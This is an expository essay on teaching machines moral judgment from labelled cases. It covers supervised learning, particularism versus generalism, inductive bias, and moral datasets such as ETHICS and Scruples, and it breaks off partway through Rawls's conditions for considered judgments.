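# Teaching Machines Right and Wrong from Labelled Cases

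## What it means to teach right and wrong by labelled cases

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Its aim, as Allen, Wallach and Smit put it in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), is to get artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents. An engineer can pursue that aim without settling whether a machine has a mind. One approach is to write moral rules into the program. Another is to collect many descriptions of particular situations, called *cases*, attach to each a *label*, which is an evaluation that people have given it, and train a learning system on the labelled cases until it can evaluate new situations. In this second approach, nobody writes a moral theory into the program, and the people who label the cases do not derive their labels from one.

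In a case familiar from the philosophical debate on abortion, Jack's survival has come to depend on Jill, who never agreed to support him, and Jill kills him to be free of the burden. Someone who holds that killing is always wrong needs to know only that Jill killed Jack to conclude that she did wrong. In *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), the philosopher Guarini gave cases like this one to a small neural network, a program made of simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training. Guarini trained it on 59 cases labelled permissible or impermissible and tested it on 267 more. The network classed killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, and letting the other person die for the same purpose as permissible.

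The two methods agree about Jill's killing of Jack. But anyone can check the deduction line by line, while the network computes its answer from connection weights set during training. If Jill merely lets Jack die, the principle about killing no longer applies, and the reasoner has to find another one or admit to having none. The network still returns an answer, as it does for any input in the right format.

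### How a system learns from labels

Guarini's network uses supervised learning. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes this as training a model to identify and respond to patterns in labelled data. It contrasts such systems with the chess computer Deep Blue, which relied on rules its programmers wrote by hand.

The training set consists of pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, where $x_i$ is a case, in the form of text or a list of numbers, and $y_i$ is its label. The system is a function $f_\theta$ that turns a case into an output. The symbol $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, of which a small network has some hundreds and a large language model many billions. A loss function $L$ measures how far an output lies from the label, and training searches for parameters that make the average loss small:

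$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The usual procedure starts from random parameters. It calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower $J$, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers $J$, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the output is the probability that the action is wrong, the label is "wrong", and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. The loss is then about 0.11 for an output of 0.9 and about 1.61 for an output of 0.2. Confident mistakes produce large losses, so the early steps of training mostly remove them.

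The formula gives every case the same weight, which matters more in ethics than in sorting photographs. Wrongly calling a murder permissible counts no more than wrongly calling a petty lie permissible, unless the builder gives the murder more weight, and choosing those weights is already a moral decision.

One objection to teaching morals this way is that children do not learn them from lists of situations with verdicts attached. *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on what deep learning can teach about human cognition, quotes the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton as saying, "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature." The paper accepts this as literally true, but replies that labels matter because they provide a way to evaluate the system's performance and so guide its improvement, which other sources of correction can also do. The objection has little force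 for an engineer anyway, since the system has to end up judging well but does not have to learn as a child does.

A label can be a verdict, as in Guarini's coding of permissible actions as 1 and impermissible ones as −1. It can also be a degree, such as 0.8 on a scale from harmless to gravely wrong, and then the natural loss is the squared difference between the output and the label.

It can also be a preference between two actions. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, report a program by Anderson and Anderson that learned from cases of this form: each case pairs two actions, one of them more ethical than the other, and describes both by whole numbers that say how far features such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy are present or absent. Anderson and Anderson had their program extract a logical rule from the cases. A more common method today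 is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the system gives every action a score $s$ and the probability that people prefer action $a$ to action $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(a) - s(b))}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of −7 and −8, because only the difference between the scores matters. A system trained only on preferences can therefore learn that a half-truth is better than a lie, without learning whether either is permissible.

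Finally, a label can name a principle, such as "breach of confidentiality". It might look as if this puts the principle into the machine. It doesn't, or at least not its content: a network that starts from random parameters learns only which cases carry the tag, and it would learn exactly as well if the tag read "category 7". (A language model is different here, because it has already met the word "confidentiality" in a great deal of text.)

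Whatever the labels, the link between case and label comes from training rather than deduction. A valid deduction guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must find a false premise. A trained function offers no such guarantee. Its output on a new case depends on the training pairs, the kind of function the builder chose, and often the random starting point, so two networks may agree on every training case and still disagree on the next one.

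### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

The standard terms for these choices come from Allen, Smit and Wallach, whose *Artificial Morality* (2005) divided the ways of building a moral machine into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of 48 systems, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues credit them with the field's first high-level classification.

In the top-down approach, the designer first states moral principles, and the program derives its judgment of each case from them. *Why Machine Ethics?* lists problems with this approach: the principles that philosophers propose often lead to incompatible recommendations, or to none, and some would require a computer to trace an action's consequences without end. In the bottom-up approach, the system learns to judge from cases or experience, without principles stated in advance. Charisi and colleagues use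 the term "hybrid" for a system that starts with a set of rules or values and modifies them as it learns.

Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), give the usual motive for hybrids, which is that rules cannot cover every scenario and that with a bottom-up system "we have no control over what the agent learns". The claim about control is too strong for labelled cases, because the builder picks the cases, decides who labels them and can test the result. But the builder cannot predict what the system will do with a case unlike the ones it has seen.

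Bottom-up is also a wider category than learning from labelled cases. It includes learning by reward, where the system acts and receives a score for what it did. The score doesn't give the correct answer, as a label would, so the system has to try other actions to find out whether one of them would have scored better. The category also includes artificial evolution, in which many slightly different programs attempt an ethical task and the ones that do well enough go on to the next round, where the algorithm recombines them. Wallach (2007) recognised early that the goal of such evolution is hard to specify, because it is unclear how to describe the survival of the "most moral" to a computer.

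Labelled cases offer one answer to Wallach's question, since the builder can treat the program that matches the most labels as the fittest. Evolution then becomes another way of adjusting $\theta$. So these branches overlap in practice, and it is more useful to distinguish them by their feedback (a correct answer, a score, survival) than by their algorithm. Recent lists of bottom-up systems mix all of these and also include language models such as Delphi. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites Delphi, which was built on 1.7 million human annotations, as its example of the approach.

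A system trained on examples can still be top-down. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a paper on autonomous vehicles, uses a codebook to fix the labels for every traffic scenario. The "utilitarian" label goes to whichever action minimises pedestrian casualties, and the "Kantian" label always goes to keeping course. A network that reproduces these labels has learned from examples to imitate a theory that somebody stated in advance. The same project also collects people's preferences between pairs of actions, and those labels record human judgment. An outsider therefore can't tell from the algorithm alone which approach a builder has taken, and has to ask how the labels were produced.

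Even when humans supply all the labels, the way the cases are described can favour one ethical theory over another. A builder who records an action's consequences but not the agent's intentions has already partly chosen to judge by consequences rather than motives. For this reason, Charisi and colleagues doubt that a learning system can ever be neutral between ethical theories.

The bottom-up approach excludes principles stated beforehand, but it may still produce them. Anderson and Anderson's program, for example, began with cases and ended with a rule that a person can read. Whether such a program produces principles depends partly on what one means by a principle. It is therefore confusing to equate top-down and bottom-up with "principles versus case based reasoning", as *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) and others do.

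### Total and contributory standards

Guarini distinguishes two readings of a sentence like "killing is wrong". Read as a *total standard*, it has no exceptions. If Jack killed Jill, Jack did wrong, whatever else is true of the situation. Read as a *contributory standard*, it means only that killing counts against an action. If Jill kills Jack in self-defence, the killing counts against her action and the self-defence counts in its favour, and her action is permissible if the self-defence outweighs the killing.

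Total standards offer certainty, but they cannot conflict with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, which calls them "absolute", points out that if two of them disagree on the same case, one must be false. Contributory standards can conflict, but they do not specify how to add up the considerations for and against.

That gap is where labelled cases come in. In the simplest model, every feature $j$ of a case has a weight $w_j$, negative if it counts against the action and positive if it counts in favour, and the action is permissible when the weights of the features present add up to more than zero. The label "permissible" on a case of killing in self-defence then means

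$$w_{\text{killing}} + w_{\text{self-defence}} > 0$$

and the label "impermissible" on a case of killing for gain means

$$w_{\text{killing}} + w_{\text{gain}} < 0$$

Each labelled case is a constraint on the weights, and training adjusts the weights to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Weights of −3 for killing, 4 for self-defence and −2 for gain satisfy both constraints, and they would still do so if the weight for gain were −0.5.

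If Jill kills Jack in self-defence but also wants to inherit his house, the first set of weights gives a sum of −1, which makes her act impermissible. The second gives 0.5, which makes it permissible. Both systems fit the training cases perfectly, so choosing between them requires more cases or some reason outside the cases.

The strict version of a contributory standard gives each feature a fixed weight. Guarini prefers a weaker version, in which a feature always counts in the same direction but by an amount that can vary with the rest of the case. Unlike a plain sum, a neural network can represent this variation. A total standard would need either a weight so large that no combination of other features could overcome it or a separate rule that overrides the sum. Engineers call total standards hard constraints and contributory standards soft constraints. Moral particularists, who hold that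 sound moral judgment does not depend on general principles, reject even the claim that a feature always counts in the same direction, because they think a feature that makes one action worse may make another better.

### Why soft computing goes with the bottom-up approach

Older work on learning from moral cases often classifies its methods as *soft computing*, a term that Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, coined in the early 1990s. In *Fuzzy logic, neural networks, and soft computing*, Zadeh (1994) defined soft computing as methods that exploit a tolerance for imprecision and uncertainty to find tractable, robust solutions that require few resources. These methods usually seek an approximate solution to a problem that may itself be imprecisely stated.

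Zadeh's example is parking a car, which people do easily because nobody specifies the final position exactly. If the car had to be within a few millimetres and a fraction of a degree of a specified position, parking would take hours or days of manoeuvring and measurement.

Zadeh counted three main components of soft computing: fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree; neural networks; and probabilistic reasoning, in which he included genetic algorithms, the best-known form of artificial evolution. According to Magdalena's *What is Soft Computing?* (2010), later lists made evolutionary computation a separate component. Magdalena also cites a definition directly relevant to moral cases: hard computing works from an explicit model of the process, while soft computing infers an implicit model from the problem specification and the available data.

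Charisi and colleagues give a similar reason for thinking that the bottom-up approach "naturally lends itself" to soft methods. They explain that in engineering, working top-down means breaking a task into smaller tasks until each can be programmed directly, which requires somebody to understand the problem fully and specify it formally. Working bottom-up means starting from instances of the desired solution, describing them by suitable parameters, and building a procedure for finding solutions. Machine learning works this way, and it needs no moral principles at the outset. Someone who can say whether many cases are right or wrong, but not what makes them so, therefore knows enough for a soft method but not for a symbolic one.

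The pairing is loose, though. Charisi and colleagues use "soft" broadly, for statistical methods and machine learning in general. They count Anderson and Anderson's program as machine learning, even though it produces rules in formal logic. The parking analogy also has limits. Most moral cases leave room for imprecision. For example, it makes no difference whether a system scores an unprovoked assault at 0.93 or 0.97. But a much smaller error reverses the verdict in cases near the line between permissible and impermissible, and those are often the cases people want help with.

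### What a builder has to do

Building such a system involves a series of tasks, and a mistake in an early one is hard to repair later. The builder first needs grounds for thinking that there is a pattern to learn. If people's judgments of similar cases followed no pattern, no method could extend them to new cases.

The builder also has to decide which situations to include, who labels them, and which features the system receives. For *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset, crowdworkers wrote the examples together with their labels, three or four other workers checked each pair, and a majority vote settled the final label. Every step affects what a system can learn from the data, and whether the labels record what is right or only what certain people think.

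The choice of method depends on the size and form of the collection. A small network or a set of fuzzy rules works for a few dozen cases with features coded by hand. For hundreds of thousands of sentences in ordinary language, the builder needs a language model, and can take an existing one and train it further on the moral cases, which is called fine-tuning.

The builder next needs to test the system on *held-out cases*, which are labelled cases kept out of training. Low loss on the training set proves little, since a program that merely stored every training case would achieve it. The builder should also try cases of a different kind from those in the training set, because the situations a system meets in use rarely match the ones collected. Matching labels may still not be enough. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) treats accuracy on the labels as one layer of evidence, and compares both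 the final judgments of people and language models and the reasons they offer for them.

The builder then has to decide whether to accept judgments that aren't derived from principles. They may be acceptable for sorting messages that a human moderator will read anyway. But a hospital that disciplines a nurse because a system tagged a conversation "breach of confidentiality" owes the nurse an explanation, and "it resembled other cases" is a weak one. If the builder cannot accept such judgments, the builder will have to put some principles back in, choosing which ones and deciding what happens when they conflict with the cases.

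## Whether there is a pattern to learn

Anyone who teaches a machine right and wrong from labelled cases assumes that whatever connects an action's features with its label carries over from one case to the next. Suppose instead that a coin toss decided whether each of a thousand actions was labelled "right" or "wrong". A large enough network could learn all thousand labels without a mistake, but it would do no better than chance on the next action, because nothing in the first thousand descriptions bears on how the next toss will fall.

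Most philosophers accept that moral properties *supervene* on non-moral ones, which means that two actions cannot differ morally without also differing in some other way. A complete description of an action therefore settles its label. But the same is true of the coin-toss labels, since each description got exactly one. Supervenience guarantees only a table with one entry per case, which doesn't help with a case that isn't in it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known critic of moral principles, makes a similar complaint. According to Sukristiono's *Debunking Moral Generalism* (2025), Dancy grants that supervenience may yield generalisations of the form "every action exactly like this one is wrong", but objects that they are so detailed that they would practically never apply twice, and that they mix the relevant facts with many irrelevant ones.

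### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from the way ordinary facts move moral judgment. Someone learns that an action broke a promise and thinks it wrong, then learns that breaking the promise saved a life and thinks it right, then learns that many more people died as a result and goes back to thinking it wrong. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that behind such judgments there must be more than a table. Sukristiono reconstructs the argument at length. In outline it runs:

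1. Situations that are alike in every descriptive respect are alike morally.
2. So there is a true, enormously long statement of the form "if an action is $D_1$ or $D_2$ or $D_3$ ..., it is right", where each $D$ is a full description.
3. Either the descriptions on this list share some pattern, or they are a random collection.
4. People see only a finite number of examples, yet they learn the word "right" and apply it to actions they have never met.
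5. Nobody could do that if the collection were random.
6. Therefore the descriptions share a pattern.

The pattern need not be one feature that all right actions have. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains this with Wittgenstein's example of games, which seem to have nothing in common except that they are games. If there were only four games, and the first and second shared a feature $F_1$, the second and third shared $F_2$, and the third and fourth shared $F_3$, then every game would have $F_1$ or $F_2$ or $F_3$. The four games also share the property of being the first, second, third or fourth, but if that counted as a pattern, anything would have one. Tsu, though a critic of the argument, thinks its defenders can distinguish such a list from "$F_1$ or $F_2$ or $F_3$". A builder has a practical reason to agree, because "$F_1$ or $F_2$ or $F_3$" can be applied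 to a fifth game once somebody describes it, while the list is a lookup table that covers only the original four.

Step 4 assumes that people apply "right" to new actions correctly, but they may not. Tsu mentions experimental work suggesting that people may have only a mixed set of dispositions to make incoherent moral judgments. Someone building a system can still draw a weaker conclusion from the argument. If people who grew up with different examples mostly agree about new cases, there is a pattern in what they *call* right, whether or not they are correct. A system can learn that pattern, but it would be learning a fact about how those people use the word.

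### Features that change sides

Particularists usually argue from *holism about reasons*. Marrone (2021), in *A particularistic moral mind*, quotes Dancy's definitions of holism and its rival, atomism. A holist thinks that a feature can count for an action in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. An atomist thinks that a feature that counts for or against an action in one case must count the same way in every case.

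Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The illegality of an action often counts against it, but may count in its favour if the point is to protest a law that interferes in private life. Wiping someone's brow may be considerate, but if that person is busy torturing someone, the considerateness doesn't make the action any better.

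*Problems for hard moral particularism* (Cecchini, 2020) sets out the argument Dancy bases on such examples. Ordinary reasons are holistic, and moral reasons are not a special kind of reason, so moral reasons are holistic too and none of them is invariant. Cecchini doubts the first premise. Sight is still reliable in standard conditions, despite the drug example, and some practical reasons look perfectly stable. For instance, a star screw calls for a star screwdriver whether the job is assembling a table or renovating a kitchen.

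That dispute is still going on, but a builder doesn't have to wait for the result, because holism is compatible with a pattern that a system can learn. Let $x_1$ be 1 if an action is illegal and 0 if not, let $x_2$ be 1 if the agent is protesting against the law in question, and score the action by

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_{12}x_1x_2$$

With $w_1 = -2$, $w_2 = 0$ and $w_{12} = 3$, illegality contributes −2 to the score of an ordinary action and +1 to the score of a protest. Illegality can therefore count for or against an action, as Dancy thinks, but a fixed formula determines which, and a learner can recover that formula if the sample contains both kinds of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that generalists, the opponents of particularism, also argue that holism is compatible with principles. Kant, for instance,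 arguably thought that an action's promoting someone's happiness counts in its favour only where the moral law permits the pursuit of that happiness.

Dancy answers that if reasons are holistic, any principles that turned out to be true would be "cosmic accidents". This may be a serious objection to moral theory, but it is a weaker one to machine learning, because a learner can use an accidental regularity as well as a necessary one for as long as it holds. However, nobody could guarantee that an accidental regularity will continue to hold.

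Holism makes the pattern harder to learn. With eight yes-or-no features, a plain sum has eight weights and a constant. Adding a term for every pair of features brings the total to 37 numbers, and adding one for every combination of any size brings it to 256. A formula with 256 numbers has one for each possible case, so it can reproduce any set of labels, including labels assigned by coin flip.

Part of the disagreement does not affect the labels. Cecchini imagines someone who has promised to pick up a friend and finds out that the friend is plotting a terrorist attack. A particularist can hold that the promise no longer gives any reason to turn up. A follower of W. D. Ross, who thought that promises always carry some weight, will reply that the promise still gives a reason but that the duty to save lives outweighs it. Both would label keeping the promise "wrong", so a system trained on this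 case would learn the same thing from either of them.

### Patterns that nobody can state

Dancy concedes that the hardest question critics raise about moral rationality is how anyone could learn from experience if particularists are right. Part of his answer in the encyclopedia entry is that past cases teach a person what to look out for and how a feature *might* matter, without forcing a verdict on the next case. His earlier reply to the argument from learning, *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), rejects the inference that if people learn by examples, there must be similarities that only a generalist could accept. According to Guarini, Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how learning about right and wrong could take place without substantive moral rules. Guarini notes that networks do run on rules, such as the training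 algorithm, but that those rules have no moral content.

A network can learn to judge moral cases without anyone stating a moral rule, and the trained network contains no sentence like "killing is wrong". It is still a finite formula, which for a small network would fit on a few printed pages. If the formula judges new cases well, there is a pattern in those cases and the weights capture enough of it to be useful. Such networks are therefore evidence that people may be unable to put a learnable pattern into words, but not that learning is possible without a pattern.

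Jackson, Pettit and Smith conflate the two claims from the opposite direction. Some particularists accept that there is a pattern but think language cannot capture it. Sukristiono reports their reply that knowing a pattern means conceptualising it, and that conceptualising always involves putting things into words. This is hard to believe if sorting new cases correctly is enough for knowing the pattern, since people recognise faces they could not describe.

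Networks may even count against particularism. The philosopher Selim Berker, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, takes particularists to hold that no finite expression captures how reasons combine into a verdict. A network that got every case right would be such an expression. Guarini also doubts that networks can support Dancy's position, and *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses the notion of a *surveyable* standard, meaning one of restricted length and complexity. A pattern can exist, and a system can learn it, even if no surveyable standard expresses it.

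Several objections that Tsu collects against Jackson, Pettit and Smith are much weaker when the aim is to build a machine. Garfield argues that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, and no one has produced a short, clear pattern even for games. Networks with millions of weights can apparently learn long, messy patterns, although people may learn differently. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people sort things by their resemblance to typical examples, which is why they identify a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin. Horty explains the same ability by defaults, such as concluding that Tweety the bird can fly until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu takes both theories to show that the members of a concept may have nothing in common. That may be true, but either theory would still give a builder enough of a pattern to use, because a program can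 calculate how closely something resembles a typical bird, and a default with known exceptions is a rule with an "unless" in it.

Some generalists claim more than this. McKeever and Ridge, whom Leibowitz quotes in *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014), explain practical wisdom as the internalisation of a "finite and manageable set" of principles that together codify all of morality. Any set of principles that a finite creature internalises must be finite, but it does not follow that the set is manageable or that it codifies all of morality. Leibowitz prefers to see moral wisdom as a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in utterly novel circumstances, which is also a fair description of a trained network.

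### The view from outside

John McDowell's objection is that there may be no pattern to learn. However many right actions one lists, he argues, there may be no way to group exactly those actions in non-moral terms, a problem philosophers call the *shapelessness* of the moral. Sukristiono illustrates it with an outsider who does not share a community's moral outlook but has noticed that its members call actions with features $D_1$ and $D_2$ right. The outsider predicts the community's verdicts well until an action with $D_1$ and $D_2$ also has $D_3$ and $D_4$, which any insider would recognise as changing the verdict.

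Tsu adds the case of an elderly man who dresses in colourful costumes and dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer, Tsu writes, would see an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch the performance several times, notice what the dances have in common, and still have no idea why the word "piety" applies. On McDowell's view, this is because the foreigner does not share the form of life that gives the word its point, including a sense of what is funny, what is outrageous and what is similar to what.

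A learning system is an outsider of this kind, so the strength of the thesis matters to a builder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a weaker version from a stronger one. On the weaker version, the meaning of a moral word contains no description in non-moral terms, but someone who knew which actions the word covers might still discover what unites them. This version is no obstacle to learning from cases, and is even a reason to teach by cases instead of definitions. On the stronger version, there is nothing to discover, and a system that receives only non-moral features will fail on new cases however many old ones it has seen. As Tsu reads the argument, McDowell claims only that there *need* be no shape, and according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that reflection on concepts could establish the stronger version. Experiments bear on it, though, because if a system with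 no moral concepts among its inputs agrees with insiders on new cases much more often than chance, then at least those cases have a shape.

Even if the stronger version is false, a large collection of cases could look complete and still lack whole kinds of wrong. Tsu gives "jade" as an example of a word that people use consistently for things without a common nature. It refers to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. A learner that had seen plenty of both would apply the word well enough, but one that had seen only jadeite would have no grounds for including nephrite. Wrongness may be like jade but with many more kinds, some of them rare.

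### Why examples never settle the next case

Even if there is a pattern, labelled cases may not be enough to identify it. Chappell (2008) observes that just sixteen dots in a grid form an indefinite number of patterns, such as four rows, four columns, or four squares of four dots each. A set of labelled cases likewise fits many patterns, which imply different labels for the next case.

With yes-or-no features it is possible to count them. Eight such features give $2^8 = 256$ possible cases. Say that people label 59 distinct ones, as many as Guarini used for training (Guarini's own cases had a different format). That leaves 197 cases, each of which could be right or wrong, so the number of complete labellings that agree with all 59 examples is

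$$2^{256-59} = 2^{197} \approx 2 \times 10^{59}$$

For any unlabelled case, exactly half of these labellings make it right and half make it wrong. Labelling one more case halves the number of labellings, but those that remain still split evenly on every unlabelled case. This continues until all 256 cases have labels and none is left to predict.

A learner that gave equal weight to every labelling that fits its examples would have no basis for predicting the labels of new cases. It has to prefer some labellings to others before seeing evidence that could justify the preference. Computer scientists call this preference the learner's *inductive bias*. Without it, a learner could store its examples but not learn from them.

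A strict bias allows only a weighted sum of the eight features, compared with a threshold. About $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ of the roughly $10^{77}$ possible labellings fit this form. That is just under $2^{44}$, so 44 further answers would single one out if each eliminated half of the remaining candidates. But a weighted sum cannot represent a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case and against it in another, so a builder who chooses one sides with the atomists against Dancy before looking at any cases. Under a looser bias, the builder specifies which features count in favour and which count against, and assumes that adding a favourable one never turns a right action into a wrong one. That allows about $5.6 \times 10^{22}$ labellings, many of which no weighted sum can produce. The formula with 256 terms excludes no labellings, so whoever uses it needs some other basis for preferring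 one labelling to another.

A large neural network can represent any of the labellings, but training is more likely to produce some than others because of the layout of the network's units, its random starting weights and the point at which training stops. Nobody writes this preference down, and nobody can fully describe it.

People have inductive biases as well. Sukristiono retells Wittgenstein's story of someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 as expected up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008. Nothing in the series up to 1000 rules this out. Other people find it bizarre because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. To an engineer, McDowell's shared form of life looks very much like a shared inductive bias.

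The argument from learning therefore has a gap when applied to machines. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reason from the fact that people learn "right" from samples, which shows at most that there is a pattern creatures with human preferences can pick up. A learner with other preferences could fit every one of the same samples and still judge new cases differently, like Wittgenstein's pupil who continues the series after 1000 with 1004, 1008.

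### What would make the preference morally sound

The usual advice in machine learning is to prefer the simplest pattern that fits, but which pattern is simplest depends on the vocabulary. Tsu uses the philosophers' invented word "grue", which applies to things that look green if examined up to today and to things that look blue if examined later. Every green thing examined so far is also grue. "Green" seems simpler, but it would not seem so to a speaker whose language had "grue" as a basic word. Tsu concludes that talk of similarity presupposes a metric, which somebody has to produce and justify. It would be a strange coincidence if right and wrong were simple in terms of whichever eight features a builder happened to record. If a sample contains no self-defence, the simplest rule that fits it may well be that killing is always wrong.

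Some preferences have a better, moral justification. Suppose that one of the eight features records whether the agent is Jack or Jill, and the builder requires the verdict to ignore it. The 256 cases then reduce to 128. If the 59 labelled cases are still distinct, 69 remain unlabelled, and the number of labellings that fit drops from $2 \times 10^{59}$ to about $6 \times 10^{20}$. The real reason for this requirement is that an action doesn't become wrong because Jill does it instead of Jack, though one could also defend it on grounds of simplicity.

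An example in Dancy's encyclopedia entry shows why consistency is not enough to identify the right principle. A person who lies to strangers but tells friends the truth is consistently following the principle "don't lie to your friends". That principle seems to lack impartiality. Similarly, if every lie in a learning system's training set is told to a friend, the labels fit both a rule against lying and a rule against lying to friends. Someone could add lies to strangers, but only after suspecting that the system might treat them differently, and there are far more possible distinctions than anyone can check.

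A particularist will warn, fairly, that no feature is safe to discard for good. Whether Jack or Jill acted matters a great deal if only Jill had made a promise. The builder then needs a feature for the promise or has to let names matter only in some cases, and choosing those cases again takes moral judgment.

One way to avoid making all these choices by hand is to start with a system that has already learned from a great deal of human writing. Such a system is more likely to extend the labelled cases to new ones as people would. But people have long treated the suffering of outsiders as less important than that of neighbours, and a system that has absorbed this habit will apply it to new cases as readily as it applies the rest. Resembling people makes a system better at predicting what they will say, but what they say may be wrong, and a builder who wants the system to depart from them has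 to decide where.

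## Choosing, labelling and describing the cases

A system learns from cases that somebody collected, labelled and described. Four large English-language collections from 2020 show how much these choices determine before training begins.

### Which cases to include

A builder can start with cases that almost everyone judges alike. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues did this in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which presents ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five tasks. Four tasks cover justice, duty, virtue and well-being, subjects taken from moral theories or traditions. The fifth covers commonsense morality, and its labels record whether the narrator of a scenario clearly should not have done what they did. For the short scenarios in this task, crowdworkers wrote pairs in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in one scenario but not in the other. Five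 other workers relabelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. They also assumed ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, even though a firefighter might do it to save someone.

Agreement among four people out of five is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. Suppose that a population splits evenly on a case, and draw five people from it at random. The chance that at least four of them give the same verdict is

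$$2\left[\binom{5}{5}+\binom{5}{4}\right]\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{12}{32} = 0.375$$

More than a third of cases that divide people evenly would therefore pass the filter. If the four also have to agree with the writer's intended verdict, 19% would still pass. Such cases are probably rare in ETHICS, but mainly because the researchers asked for clear ones from the start.

The longer commonsense scenarios come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their lives and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The filter is much stricter for these scenarios, which need at least 100 votes, with 95% or more for the same verdict.

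The same forum also supplies disputed cases. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 of the forum's anecdotes with 626,714 judgments and kept the disagreements. A judgment can blame the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. In one anecdote, the author shut the door on an insurance salesperson before the man could speak, and a friend called this rude. All seven voters blamed the salesperson.

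Even the way of counting votes can change a label. Lourie and colleagues count the people who give a verdict in a direct reply to the post, while Hendrycks and colleagues add up the upvotes on those replies. A post might have ten replies that blame its author, with one upvote each, and one reply that defends the author, with 200 upvotes. By the first method, 10 of 11 people blame the author. By the second, just over 95% of the votes favour the author, so the post qualifies for ETHICS as a clear case of doing nothing wrong.

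Some collections record considerations that bear on a case instead of a verdict on the case as a whole. For *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers wrote 292,000 "rules of thumb" about 104,000 one-sentence situations. The situation "punching a friend who stole from me" led to four: it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal from others, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want to take revenge. These rules work like contributory standards, and no label records which of them outweighs the others. A system trained on them can learn which considerations people would raise about a situation without learning how to reach a verdict on it.

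In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) used some of these rules as writing prompts. A worker picked one as the norm for a story and added a situation, an intention, two actions that fulfil the intention (one respecting the norm, the other breaking it), and a consequence of each action. The researchers left out controversial norms and kept 12,000 of about 14,000 stories.

| Dataset | Built by | Cases | Labels |
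|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Hendrycks and colleagues | Over 130,000 examples, mostly by crowdworkers | Verdicts, character traits or comparisons that passed a filter for agreement |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Forbes and colleagues | 104,000 one-sentence situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories | Rules of thumb, with ratings on 12 dimensions |
| Moral Stories | Emelin and colleagues | 12,000 stories of seven sentences | Which of two actions respects a given norm |
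| Scruples | Lourie and colleagues | 32,766 anecdotes from Reddit and 10,000 pairs of short actions | Number of people who chose each verdict |

In Scruples, people judged events that had already happened. In Moral Stories and the short ETHICS scenarios, the writer knew the label first and invented an action to fit it. That tends to produce wrongdoing as people imagine it, such as kicking a dog. The forum used for Scruples has the opposite bias, because people mostly ask for a verdict when they expect some doubt about it. Neither sample resembles the mix of cases a deployed system would meet. Moral Stories is also less bottom-up than it appears, since an action counts as "immoral" because it breaks a norm stated beforehand, although that norm came from a crowdworker and not from a moral theory.

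Most cases in each of the four collections are about everyday life with family, friends, neighbours and flatmates. A hospital that wants to detect breaches of confidentiality would find few useful cases there, so it would have to collect its own and decide who is qualified to label them.

### Whose judgments to use

The philosopher John Rawls faced a similar problem in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He hoped to find reasonable moral principles by studying the judgments of sensible people, so he had to specify which people and which judgments to study.

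According to Rawls, a competent judge has at least normal intelligence and knows the facts of the case and how the world generally works. The judge is also reasonable, which means looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider and allowing for one's own prejudices. The judge can imagine each of the conflicting interests as if it were their own. Rawls deliberately left the judge's conclusions out of this definition. He wanted to support principles by showing that competent judges follow them, which would be circular if "competent" meant "follows these principles".

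Not everything a competent judge thinks is worth collecting. Rawls counted a judgment as *considered* only if it meets seven conditions:

1. The judge will not suffer for it.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from it.
3. It concerns an actual conflict of interests, preferably an everyday one that is not especially difficult.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
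5. The judge feels certain of it.
6. Competent judges at other times and places have judged similar cases the same way.
7. The judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

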